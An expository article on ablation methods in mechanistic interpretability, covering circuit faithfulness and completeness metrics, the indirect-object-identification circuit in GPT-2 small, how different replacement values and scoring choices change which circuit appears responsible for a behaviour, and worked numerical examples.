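# Ablation as evidence that a circuit is responsible for a model's behaviour, and what the unexplained remainder means

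## What does it mean for part of a network to be responsible for a behaviour?

Ablation is a method for finding out which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher switches a part off, runs the network again and looks at what has changed. If a language model can no longer choose between "is" and "are" when twenty of its internal units are switched off, those units were probably involved in choosing verb forms. Ablation is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by reverse-engineering their computations.

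The idea is older than computers. In the nineteenth century, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and observed which abilities the animals lost. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, borrowed the term "ablation" in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Engineers had built every component of these systems but could not tell how much each one added to overall performance without removing it and measuring again.

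A trained neural network is a harder case because nobody designed its internal parts, so the researcher has to decide what counts as a part before removing one. But a network is much easier to experiment on than a brain. A researcher can intervene on any unit, undo the change and repeat the test on thousands of inputs. Causal evidence about human brains has to come from natural experiments such as brain damage, or from fairly coarse magnetic stimulation, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025).

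### Graph, behaviour, circuit, remainder

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and then gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that all later components take as input.

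This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph. The nodes are components, and an edge runs from each component to every later one, starting at the input and ending at the logits. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. Early work used features as nodes, meaning human-interpretable properties that the network encodes. Later studies also used whole components such as attention heads, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues recount in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024).

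A behaviour here is a set of inputs together with a score for the output. For subject-verb agreement, the inputs might be phrases like "The keys on the cabinet", and the score might be the probability the model gives to plural verbs minus the probability it gives to singular ones. Changing the inputs or the score defines a different behaviour, which may depend on different nodes. A claim that part of a network is responsible for a behaviour therefore applies only to a particular score on particular inputs.

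A circuit is a subgraph, a chosen set of nodes and edges, that researchers believe produces the behaviour. The remainder is everything else, which is usually almost the whole model. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits for ten language tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, each time keeping the smallest set of top-ranked edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The circuit for subject-verb agreement used 0.71% of the edges on average, and one for recalling the colours of objects used 3%. They stopped at 85% because recovery climbs quickly at first and then very slowly, so reaching 100% would mean adding many edges that each contribute very little.

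### A historical case: indirect object identification

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. OpenAI released this model in 2019, and it was orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A typical IOI prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary".

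Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their score was the logit difference: the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. (A logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.)

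A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to identify 26 attention heads that appear to carry out this procedure, and sorted them into seven classes. A head "attends to" a token when it draws its information mainly from that token's position.

| Class of head | Number | Role in outline |
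|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about each token onto the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repeat by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
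| Negative name mover | 2 | Push the other way and lower that logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the name movers' job when those are off |

They then tested the circuit by ablating the attention heads outside it. Ablating a node means replacing its output with a value that lacks its normal information about the input, such as zero, an average, or the value from some other input. Here they used an average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The score fell by 0.46, which is 13% of 3.56, so the headline figure is that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

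Wang and colleagues left the MLPs on when they measured that figure, so they ablated only the attention part of the remainder. The MLPs do matter, since switching off all of them after the first layer brought the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model preferred the wrong name. The figure also depends on how one ablates. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking variations in method often led to significantly different scores for a circuit.

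GPT-2 small is now of historical interest, but researchers still use the task because so much is known about it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study the prompts that the model gets wrong, partly because the results could be compared with the earlier circuit work.

### Two experiments

A circuit can be "responsible" for a behaviour in at least two senses, each tested by a different experiment. The circuit is necessary if the behaviour disappears when researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the network running. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate the rest of the network and leave the circuit running. The 87% for IOI comes from the second kind of experiment.

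A circuit can pass one test and fail the other, and *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) describes both cases. A circuit is necessary but not sufficient if it performs one step of a longer computation and nothing else can perform that step. If it performs the whole computation but another part of the model can too, it is sufficient, and removing it changes little. The three name movers in GPT-2 small are a partial example of this redundancy. Turning off all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

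Researchers therefore have to run both tests. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used a discovery method that looks only for sufficient circuits, so it tested necessity separately by ablating the highest-ranked edges from the full model. Removing 20 of these edges lowered the normalised score from 1 in the intact model to below 0.1 in every model tested. Removing other sets of 20 edges did no comparable damage. This control matters because a network might break after losing any 20 edges, in which case the result would not be evidence that these particular edges are necessary.

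The entire model trivially passes both tests, since it is necessary and sufficient for everything it does. Researchers therefore add a third requirement, minimality, which means that the circuit should contain nothing the behaviour does not need. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once. They add that components outside a good circuit may still play important roles, such as handling edge cases.

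### Putting numbers on it

Both experiments give a score, and a raw score is hard to read without knowing what the model would get with nothing working. The usual measure, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) set out in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, builds this in. Let $m$ be the average score on the task, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit with the remainder ablated, and $\emptyset$ the "empty" circuit, that is, the model with everything ablated. Then

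$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

The denominator is the whole distance between a model with everything off and the intact model. The numerator is how much of that distance the circuit covers by itself. For the opposite experiment, replace $C$ with $M \setminus C$, the model with the circuit ablated and the remainder running:

$$\text{completeness score} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

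According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0. Lower completeness scores are better, even though the name suggests the opposite.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 and the model with everything ablated has 1.0. The circuit alone gets 3.4, and the remainder alone gets 2.5. Faithfulness is (3.4 − 1.0)/(4.0 − 1.0) = 0.8, so the circuit looks good by this measure. The completeness score is (2.5 − 1.0)/(4.0 − 1.0) = 0.5, which means half of the performance survives without the circuit.

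The two numbers come from separate experiments and need not add up to 1. If two parts of the model each do the whole job, each has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 1. If the job needs two steps and the circuit performs only one of them, both scores can be 0. The desired result, a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0, rules out both situations.

Subtracting the baseline can change the result a lot. In the example, the plain ratio $m(C)/m(M)$ is 0.85, close to the faithfulness of 0.8. If the model with everything ablated had scored 3.0 instead of 1.0, the plain ratio would still be 0.85, but faithfulness would fall to 0.4, because the fully ablated model would already achieve most of the circuit's score. This can happen in practice, since a node's average value may still contain general information about the task. The 87% for IOI is a plain ratio, which equals faithfulness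 in the later sense only if the baseline is zero. Barez and colleagues still define their sufficiency score as a plain ratio, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Hanna and colleagues interpret a value below 1 as a sign that the circuit lacks edges that help with the task, and a value above 1 as a sign that it lacks edges that hurt performance, such as those of the negative name movers in IOI. Whether a value above 1 is good depends on the aim, so *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, splits faithfulness into two measures. One rewards circuits that perform well, and the other rewards circuits that stay close to the full model's behaviour. *MIB* computes both at many circuit sizes so that the result does not depend on one choice of size.

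### Two meanings of completeness

When Wang and colleagues introduced the word "completeness" for circuits, they gave it a different and stricter definition because they were worried about redundancy. If a model has two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer, a researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness but miss half of the mechanism.

Their remedy was to damage the circuit and the full model in the same way and see whether they still agree. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the gap

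$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In the imaginary model, let $K$ be the whole of the sub-circuit that the researcher found. Removing it from the circuit leaves nothing, while removing it from the model leaves the twin, which still gives the right answer. The gap is large, and the omission comes to light.

When $K$ is the entire circuit, Wang and colleagues' gap becomes $|m(\emptyset) - m(M \setminus C)|$, which is the numerator of the later completeness score, apart from the sign. The later test therefore checks only one of the subsets covered by the original, so a circuit can pass the later test and still fail the original.

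The later version prevailed mostly because people can compute it. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues sampled some at random and also tried removing each class of heads as a whole, and the gap stayed small in both cases. They then ran a greedy search for the most damaging subsets and found gaps of up to 3.09. The largest gap is 87% of the full model's 3.56, a figure unrelated to the other 87%. It counts against the circuit because it shows that, for some subsets, the damaged circuit and the damaged model behave very differently. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not tell from them what the circuit was missing.

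(There is even a third usage. Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for how much of the behaviour the identified components account for, so that high is good again. A bare completeness score means little without its definition.)

Wang and colleagues also remove nodes in combination to test minimality. A node passes if there is some set of other nodes whose removal makes this node matter to the circuit's score. For example, with three of the four induction heads already off, switching off the fourth took the score from 2.12 to 0.97. All 26 heads passed, but some only barely. The least important backup heads moved the score from 0.45 to 0.41, a change of about 1% of the full model's score.

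### Three claims

A phrase like "the circuit for IOI" combines three claims. The first is that the circuit matters to the behaviour, which we can test by ablating the circuit. The second is that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, which we can test by ablating the rest of the network. The third is that we know what the circuit computes. Neither experiment tests this directly, so a set of heads can pass both tests without anyone knowing what the heads do.

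For IOI, the evidence about function came largely from measurements other than ablation. To test whether name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues simulated a head attending perfectly to a name and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. This happened more than 95% of the time for name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They listed the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads and the effect of the MLPs among the things they did not understand.

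More recent work shows that a circuit's faithfulness can be a poor guide to how well people understand it. Arora and colleagues found circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that reach near-perfect faithfulness and completeness with only about 200 neurons. Their method ranks neurons by estimated effect on the score and keeps the top ones, and it works whether or not anyone can interpret any of them. Marks and colleagues studied a harder form of the same task in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. They cut their circuit to 86 nodes so that they could annotate it by hand, and its faithfulness was only 0.21. They could still describe its algorithm in plain words: some nodes detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the clause that separates it from the verb, and others promote the matching verb form.

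## What takes the place of a removed component?

Every ablation replaces a component's output with some other value, and the result depends partly on that value. This is true even when the component is left out, because later components still compute on the running total. Leaving an attention head out of that sum is the same as having it output zero, which it may never do in normal use.

Let $a(x)$ be the value of a node on input $x$, and let $M(x;\tilde a)$ be the model's output on $x$ when a researcher overwrites that node with $\tilde a$ and recomputes everything downstream. Ablation methods differ in their choice of $\tilde a$.

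| Method | Replacement $\tilde a$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What if the node added nothing to the running total? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[a(x')]$, an average over a dataset | What if the node gave its average output every time? |
| Resample | $a(x')$, for a random other input $x'$ | What if the node had processed a different input? |
| Counterfactual | $a(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is an edited copy of $x$ | What if the input had differed only in the detail that matters? |
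| Noise | $a(x)+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ random | What if the node's output were less precise? |
| Optimal | $\arg\min_c \mathbb{E}_x\,L(M(x;c),M(x))$ | How well could the model do with no information from this node? |

In the last row, $L$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from its normal output. Counterfactual ablation is a special case of resample ablation in which the donor (the input that supplies the replacement value) is a copy of the original input with one detail changed, such as the names in an IOI sentence. Many papers call counterfactual ablation resample or interchange ablation.

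### A node that never changes

Suppose a tiny model answers "yes" when its logit $z$ is positive and "no" when it is negative, where

$$z = 2A + B - 4.$$

Node $A$ is 0 or 1 equally often, depending on the input, and node $B$ is always 3, so $z$ is −1 or +1. We can suppose the model is always right.

| Ablation | $z$ when $A$ was 0 | $z$ when $A$ was 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | +1 | 100% |
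| $B$, zero | −4 | −2 | 50% |
| $B$, mean or resample | −1 | +1 | 100% |
| $A$, zero | −1 | −1 | 50% |
| $A$, mean | 0 | 0 | undecided |
| $A$, resample | −1 or +1 | −1 or +1 | 50% |
| $A$, counterfactual | +1 | −1 | 0% |

Zero-ablating $B$ makes every logit negative and halves the accuracy, although $B$ carries no information about the input. The accuracy falls because the model relies on $B$ being 3 to set the threshold for $A$, not because $B$ helps to tell "yes" from "no". Mean ablation changes nothing here, so a researcher who used it would leave $B$ out of the circuit.

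Although $A$ carries all the information, the result of removing it depends on what replaces it. Mean ablation sets $A$ to 0.5, a value it never takes, which puts every input exactly on the decision boundary. In a real model, some small influence from elsewhere would then decide the answer. Zero ablation makes the model output "no" every time. Resampling gives $A$ the wrong value half the time, and a counterfactual donor with the opposite answer gives it the wrong value every time.

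That 0% can't come from missing information alone, since a model that had only lost $A$ could still guess right half the time. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of false information "spoofing". Spoofing can make the model treat one input as another. It can also conflict with what other components carry, putting the model in a state that never occurred in training. The distinction matters a lot for some scores, such as the usual logarithmic loss, where a model that gives two answers equal probability has a loss of about 0.69 and one that is certain of the wrong answer has an infinite loss.

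### How each replacement can mislead

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but its results are often the hardest to interpret. A real node can have a constant part like $B$ and a varying part like $A$, and zero ablation removes both. Zero is a more natural choice for networks trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, so the network learns to treat zero as a missing value. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also tends to spread each job over many nodes, which makes the job harder to locate.

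Mean ablation keeps the part of a component's output that is constant across inputs, which is usually what a researcher wants. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant replacement if the rest of the model is linear in the node's value and the error is a squared distance. Networks are highly nonlinear, so the mean can be a very poor replacement. It can also leak information about the prompt. Li and Janson's IOI prompts varied in length, and only the longest reached the last position, so the mean there would have identified that prompt. They pooled the later positions to prevent this.

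Resample ablation inserts a value that the node actually produces on another input, the donor, which may have little in common with the original. Li and Janson compared IOI with the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes sentences like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. All Greater-Than prompts share one template, so a donor matches the original nearly word for word, while IOI has several templates, so a donor may differ at almost every position. For the circuits their search method found, changing from mean to resample ablation raised the loss from 0.033 to 0.056 on Greater-Than and from 0.264 to 1.779 on IOI. Most of the extra loss on IOI probably comes from mismatched sentences and has little to do with indirect objects.

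Counterfactual ablation avoids this mismatch, but it requires edited prompts, which are hard to write for some questions. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so the activations no longer line up. The edited prompt also shares most of its content with the original, so some useful information about the input may survive the ablation.

Noise ablation also leaves some information behind, and strong noise can push activations well outside their normal range. Its best-known use is in a method for locating facts by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022). They took prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and added noise to the subject's embeddings, the input vectors that represent its tokens. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. They then restored components to their normal values to see which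 ones brought back the answer "Paris".

Li and Janson repeated this in GPT-2 XL, using an optimised constant in place of noise. The constant reduced the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 8.7%, while noise reduced it to 12.3%. The constant also located the fact more sharply. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while with noise no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

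A common argument for resampling, which *MIB* relies on, is that it only sets components to values they would actually take. This is true of each value separately, but Li and Janson object that the combination is nearly always new. They argue that a neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so changing one neuron alone produces a combination that the model never produces by itself. If they are right, almost every ablation is off-distribution to some degree, and what matters is how much damage the replacement does beyond the loss of information.

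### Datasets, connections and positions

Mean and resample ablation remove whatever varies across a dataset and keep whatever is constant, so what they remove depends on the dataset. Suppose that $B$ in the tiny model is 3 on yes-or-no questions and 0 on all other text. The mean of $B$ over questions is 3, so mean ablation with that value doesn't change the model's output on them. Over a dataset in which a third of the texts are questions, the mean is 1, so mean ablation of the same node changes $z$ to $2A - 3$, which is always negative.

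Researchers also choose whether to ablate nodes or edges. Overwriting a node changes what every later component receives from it, while overwriting an edge changes what only one of those components receives. They can even ablate whole paths from input to output, but this is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Accuracy can be much higher when a test keeps all the outgoing edges of a circuit's nodes than when it keeps only the circuit's own edges. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in five models from the open Pythia family. The model sees a random sequence such as "A B C D", then some other tokens, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". They ran an edge-finding method on five sets of such inputs and took the edges it selected every time. With only those edges running,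 accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62. When they also kept every other outgoing edge of the same nodes, it rose to between 0.51 and 0.99. The increase was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. A claim about particular edges therefore needs a test that ablates the other edges, including those that leave the same nodes.

Researchers also have to choose the token positions at which to ablate a component. A transformer applies each component at every token, but the component's supposed role may concern only one of them. In the IOI circuit, for example, the duplicate token heads perform their role at the second "John". A researcher can keep such a head intact at every position, or keep it only at that position and ablate it elsewhere. Most automated methods either keep a component at all positions or ablate it at all of them.

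Finally, an experimenter can run the model on the normal input and ablate components, or run it on an altered input and restore the circuit's normal activations. The two methods differ because restoring a node sends the original signal along all its outgoing edges, including those the circuit leaves out.

### Three circuits under different methods

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders tested how much these choices matter. They first compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices. Then they remeasured the faithfulness of three published circuits in several ways.

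For IOI, the original 87% came from mean-ablating nodes at specific token positions. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores. Resampling gave lower scores than using means, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. The version closest to the original hypothesis uses specific edges at specific positions, and its median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Some other combinations scored below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

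Smaller details also affected the scores. They were higher when the two names came in the order "John and Mary ... John" than in the order "Mary and John ... John". They rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and they depended on whether one averages before or after computing percentages. Scores for individual prompts varied widely around the average, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

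The docstring circuit, from a four-layer attention-only model, predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. The original test resampled nodes and did not distinguish between token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit scored much higher with mean ablation than with resampling. It scored low when they distinguished between positions, which had the opposite effect on IOI. They took this as a sign that the circuit does significant computation at positions its published description leaves out.

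The third circuit recalls which sport an athlete plays, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. There are three possible sports, so guessing gives 33%, and the model scored roughly that when Miller and colleagues mean-ablated everything. When they resampled everything, it scored 0%, and so did the circuit. Each donor prompt named a player of a different sport, so the ablated components were promoting a wrong answer, just as a counterfactual donor does for $A$ in the tiny model. The circuit did far better under mean ablation. Miller and colleagues didn't treat the 0% as a refutation, because the original study was meant to find where recall happens, not a complete circuit.

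They then turned to a case where the right circuit is known. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know what the transformer computes. One such program outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge in its transformer carries only information about position, which is the same for every input of a given length. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. An earlier study had searched for the circuit with resampling but compared the results with the zero-ablation circuit, and its three search methods seemed to fail. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once they were adjusted to ablate edges and their results were compared with the circuit that matched the type of ablation used.

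Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until one specifies the ablation method, because the method partly determines the task. They recommend zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 small produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only what picks the right name when a name comes next.

This accounts well for the positional edge and for $B$ in the tiny model, but less well for some of the other findings. It is hard to think of a question about GPT-2 small whose answer should depend on how many prompts were averaged, so that part of the variation looks more like measurement error.

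### Choosing the best constant

Li and Janson try to reduce this error with their own method, optimal ablation, which replaces a node with the constant that keeps the ablated model's output as close as possible to its normal output on the task. They start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains the network, but leave the model's weights unchanged.

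No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage. Let $g(c)$ be the average loss when the constant is $c$. Zero and mean ablation each use one particular constant. Resampling amounts to drawing constants at random, so its loss is an average of values of $g$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a}[g(\tilde a)] \ge \min_c g(c).$$

The optimal constant contains no more information about the current input than the others do. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage above this minimum to spoofing. (The argument doesn't cover noise or counterfactual ablation, where the replacement still depends on the input.)

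By this measure, most of the damage in earlier experiments came from spoofing. For the median head or MLP on the IOI task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. Circuits also had lower loss under optimal ablation. When 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges were kept, the best IOI circuit had 32% less loss than under counterfactual ablation, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resampling.

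Li and Janson also compared handmade circuits with circuits from an automated search. Under the older methods, the search found smaller IOI circuits with about 85% less loss than the handmade one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. They count this in favour of their method, since careful manual work should have found the important parts. This reasoning depends on the handmade circuits being roughly right, which is part of what needs testing.

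Choosing the most favourable constant can make a circuit look better than it is. Li and Janson acknowledge that it may activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small give some reason to doubt this, since they mostly contribute when other heads are ablated.

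A related worry is that optimising the constants could teach a circuit the task, much as extra training would. To check, Li and Janson optimised constants for random IOI circuits of 400 to 500 edges. These had an average loss of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for the circuit from their search. The optimised constants did improve the random circuits, whose loss under mean ablation was 4.53, but left them far from solving the task. This makes it unlikely that constants can turn an arbitrary set of components into a working circuit, but they might still make up for a small gap in a circuit that is nearly right.

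Optimal ablation is therefore more convincing when a circuit fails than when it succeeds. If the circuit fails with the best constants, it will fail with any others, provided that the optimisation worked. A success shows only that the circuit works with some set of constants.

The optimisation is also expensive. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which aims to shrink networks by removing units, has a cheaper version. If one approximates the loss by a quadratic, the best constant is

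$$c^\star = \frac{\sum_s h_s a_s}{\sum_s h_s} - \frac{\sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s},$$

where $a_s$ is the unit's value on input $s$, and $g_s$ and $h_s$ are the slope and curvature of the loss there. The first term is an average that gives more weight to inputs with higher curvature. If the curvature is the same everywhere and the slopes cancel out, the formula reduces to the ordinary mean.

### Current practice

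There is still no single standard. *MIB* tests every circuit with counterfactual ablation and specifies the edited copy of each prompt, because the copy largely defines the task. For instance, if the copy of an IOI sentence replaces one of the original names with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

*MIB* also compares circuits that one search method found using different ablations. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits found with counterfactual ablation had a distance of 0.03 from the full model's behaviour, compared with 0.29 for means and 0.30 for optimal constants. *MIB* treats this result as expected, because the test also uses counterfactual ablation. Counterfactuals did slightly worse than the other two in a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect recovery of the known edges, the search scored 0.73 with counterfactuals,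 0.77 with optimal constants and 0.78 with means. These differences are slight and come from one small model, but they suggest that much of the counterfactual method's lead in GPT-2 small comes from using the same kind of ablation as the test.

Papers from 2026 vary in their main ablation method, and several use a second one as a check. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used zero ablation on six tasks and found that their conclusions also held under mean ablation. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) used mean ablation as its main method and zero ablation as a harsher check, under which its faithfulness scores varied more. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) ran one circuit-finding algorithm with both interchange and zero ablation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, allows zero, mean or resampled values in its definition of faithfulness.

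Sometimes the choice of replacement makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every example sum is one too large, so the model should also add one to its own answer. Ablating the heads responsible for the extra one returned the model to ordinary addition 100% of the time, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or the value from a matching prompt.

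In other cases the choice of replacement decides the result. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used interchange ablation throughout, then tried mean ablation on some of its docstring circuits. The circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that held up under other methods generally kept most of the model's edges. This fits the idea that the choice matters more when more of the model is replaced, as it is when testing the small circuits researchers most want.

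Trying a second ablation method doesn't always settle the matter either. Bayat Makou and colleagues found separate circuits for common and rare words, and tested whether the edges specific to one group of words helped that group most. Under resampling they did, by a small but statistically significant margin. The advantage almost vanished under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation, so the researchers attributed the advantage to resampling. But zero ablation had reduced the larger models to near chance, which left little to measure. In the three largest models, the advantage was bigger under mean ablation than under resampling, at about 0.07 compared with 0.03 in Pythia-1B. Their check shows that the result is fragile, but not which method is right.

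## How is the effect on the model's decisions measured?

To measure an ablation's effect, researchers compare the model's logits on each input before and after the ablation and reduce the difference to a score. The choice among the usual scores can change which of two ablations appears more damaging.

The model's decision is the answer with the highest logit. If there are only two possible answers, the decision depends only on the sign of $d$, the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. The margin is $|d|$, the distance from the decision boundary at $d = 0$. An ablation that changes $d$ by $\Delta$ flips the decision when $d$ and $d + \Delta$ have opposite signs, so a shift smaller than the margin cannot flip it.

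| Score | Definition | Behaviour near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | $d$ | Zero at the boundary, equally sensitive everywhere |
| Probability difference | $p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{wrong}}$ | Zero at the boundary, most sensitive there |
| KL divergence | $\sum_y p_M(y)\ln\frac{p_M(y)}{p_A(y)}$ | Small for any small shift, even one that crosses |
| Accuracy | Share of inputs answered correctly | Changes only when an input crosses |
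| Flip rate | Share of inputs where the ablated model's answer differs from the full model's | Changes only when an input crosses |

$p_M$ and $p_A$ are the probabilities that the full model and the ablated model give to each possible answer $y$. KL divergence compares all of these probabilities, so it can be used without specifying which answer is correct. When there are only two possible answers, the probability difference equals $\tanh(d/2)$, where $d$ is the logit difference, so it changes little when $d$ is far from zero. For example, raising $d$ from 3 to 5 raises it only from 0.91 to 0.99.

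Decisions can also flip without changing accuracy. If the full model and the circuit each get 90 of 100 inputs right but have no errors in common, 20 decisions have flipped.

Circuit research usually uses logit difference. *MIB* does too, but warns that no choice is perfect and that the score partly defines the task. Logit difference registers partial effects that accuracy misses, such as an ablation lowering $d$ from 3 to 1. Its main weakness is that it compares only two answers, and a language model can rank a third answer above both. When *MIB* let models continue IOI prompts freely, GPT-2 small gave the right name 92% of the time and the much larger Llama-3.1 8B only 69%. A circuit could therefore preserve the gap between the two names even though the model's top answer changed to some other word.

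The choice of score also affects which components researchers find. Bayat Makou and colleagues review earlier work in which different combinations of score and ablation method identified different subsets of the IOI heads, and no combination recovered all the known heads.

### A small shift that matters and a large one that doesn't

A full model might favour the right answer on two inputs, with logit differences of 0.1 and 3. Ablation X lowers the first difference by 0.2, to −0.1, and leaves the second at 3. Ablation Y leaves the first at 0.1 and lowers the second by 2, to 1.

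| Score | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit difference | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Average fall in probability difference | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Average KL divergence | 0.0025 | 0.085 |
| Accuracy after ablation | 50% | 100% |
| Flip rate | 50% | 0% |

Only X flips a decision, even though its average shift is a tenth of Y's and its KL divergence is about a thirtieth of Y's. A researcher who ranked components by any of the first three scores would put X's component below Y's and might leave X's component out of the circuit.

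Neither ranking is wrong. Ablating Y removed most of the model's confidence on the second input, and a small further disturbance could now flip its answer. But an average shift doesn't show which components the model's answers depend on.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, looked for this kind of disagreement in real circuits. They ran four circuit-finding methods on four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI and Greater-Than. They paired circuits of equal size from the same method and ranked the two circuits in each pair by KL divergence on 100 prompts. Then they counted how often each circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 other prompts or, for Greater-Than, a late enough year. With resample ablation in both steps, the circuit with the lower KL divergence did worse on answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Over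 all four methods, the rate was 18.0% for KL divergence and only slightly lower for logit difference (16.4%) and probability difference (17.6%).

These reversals were mostly small. The circuit that KL divergence wrongly favoured did worse by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average, or one or two prompts out of 100, so some reversals are probably sampling noise. The answer counts may be more informative. The published IOI circuit matched the full model's answer on 99% of the test prompts, a published circuit for completing acronyms did so on 88%, and the published docstring circuit did so on only 34%.

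### Averages that cancel

Most faithfulness scores average over inputs, so an error in one direction can cancel an error in the other. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3 on each of two inputs, and the circuit's are 1 and 5. If the baseline is 0, faithfulness is 3/3 = 1, a perfect score, although the circuit is off by 2 on each input. If the circuit's values were −1 and 7, faithfulness would still be 1, but the circuit would get the first decision wrong.

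Dividing before averaging doesn't stop the errors from cancelling, since the separate ratios 1/3 and 5/3 also average 1. The errors stop cancelling only if the score doesn't depend on their sign. In the first version of the example, the average absolute error is 2. KL divergence is never negative, so it can't cancel either, and here it averages about 0.11.

A separate ratio for each input is also unstable when the full model is close to the baseline on that input. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two inputs are 0.1 and 3, the circuit's are 1.1 and 3, and the baseline is again 0. The ratio of the averages is 4.1/3.1, or about 1.3. The average of the ratios is (11 + 1)/2, or 6, because the first ratio's denominator is only 0.1. Small denominators are a likely source of the extreme percentages that Miller and colleagues found for individual IOI prompts.

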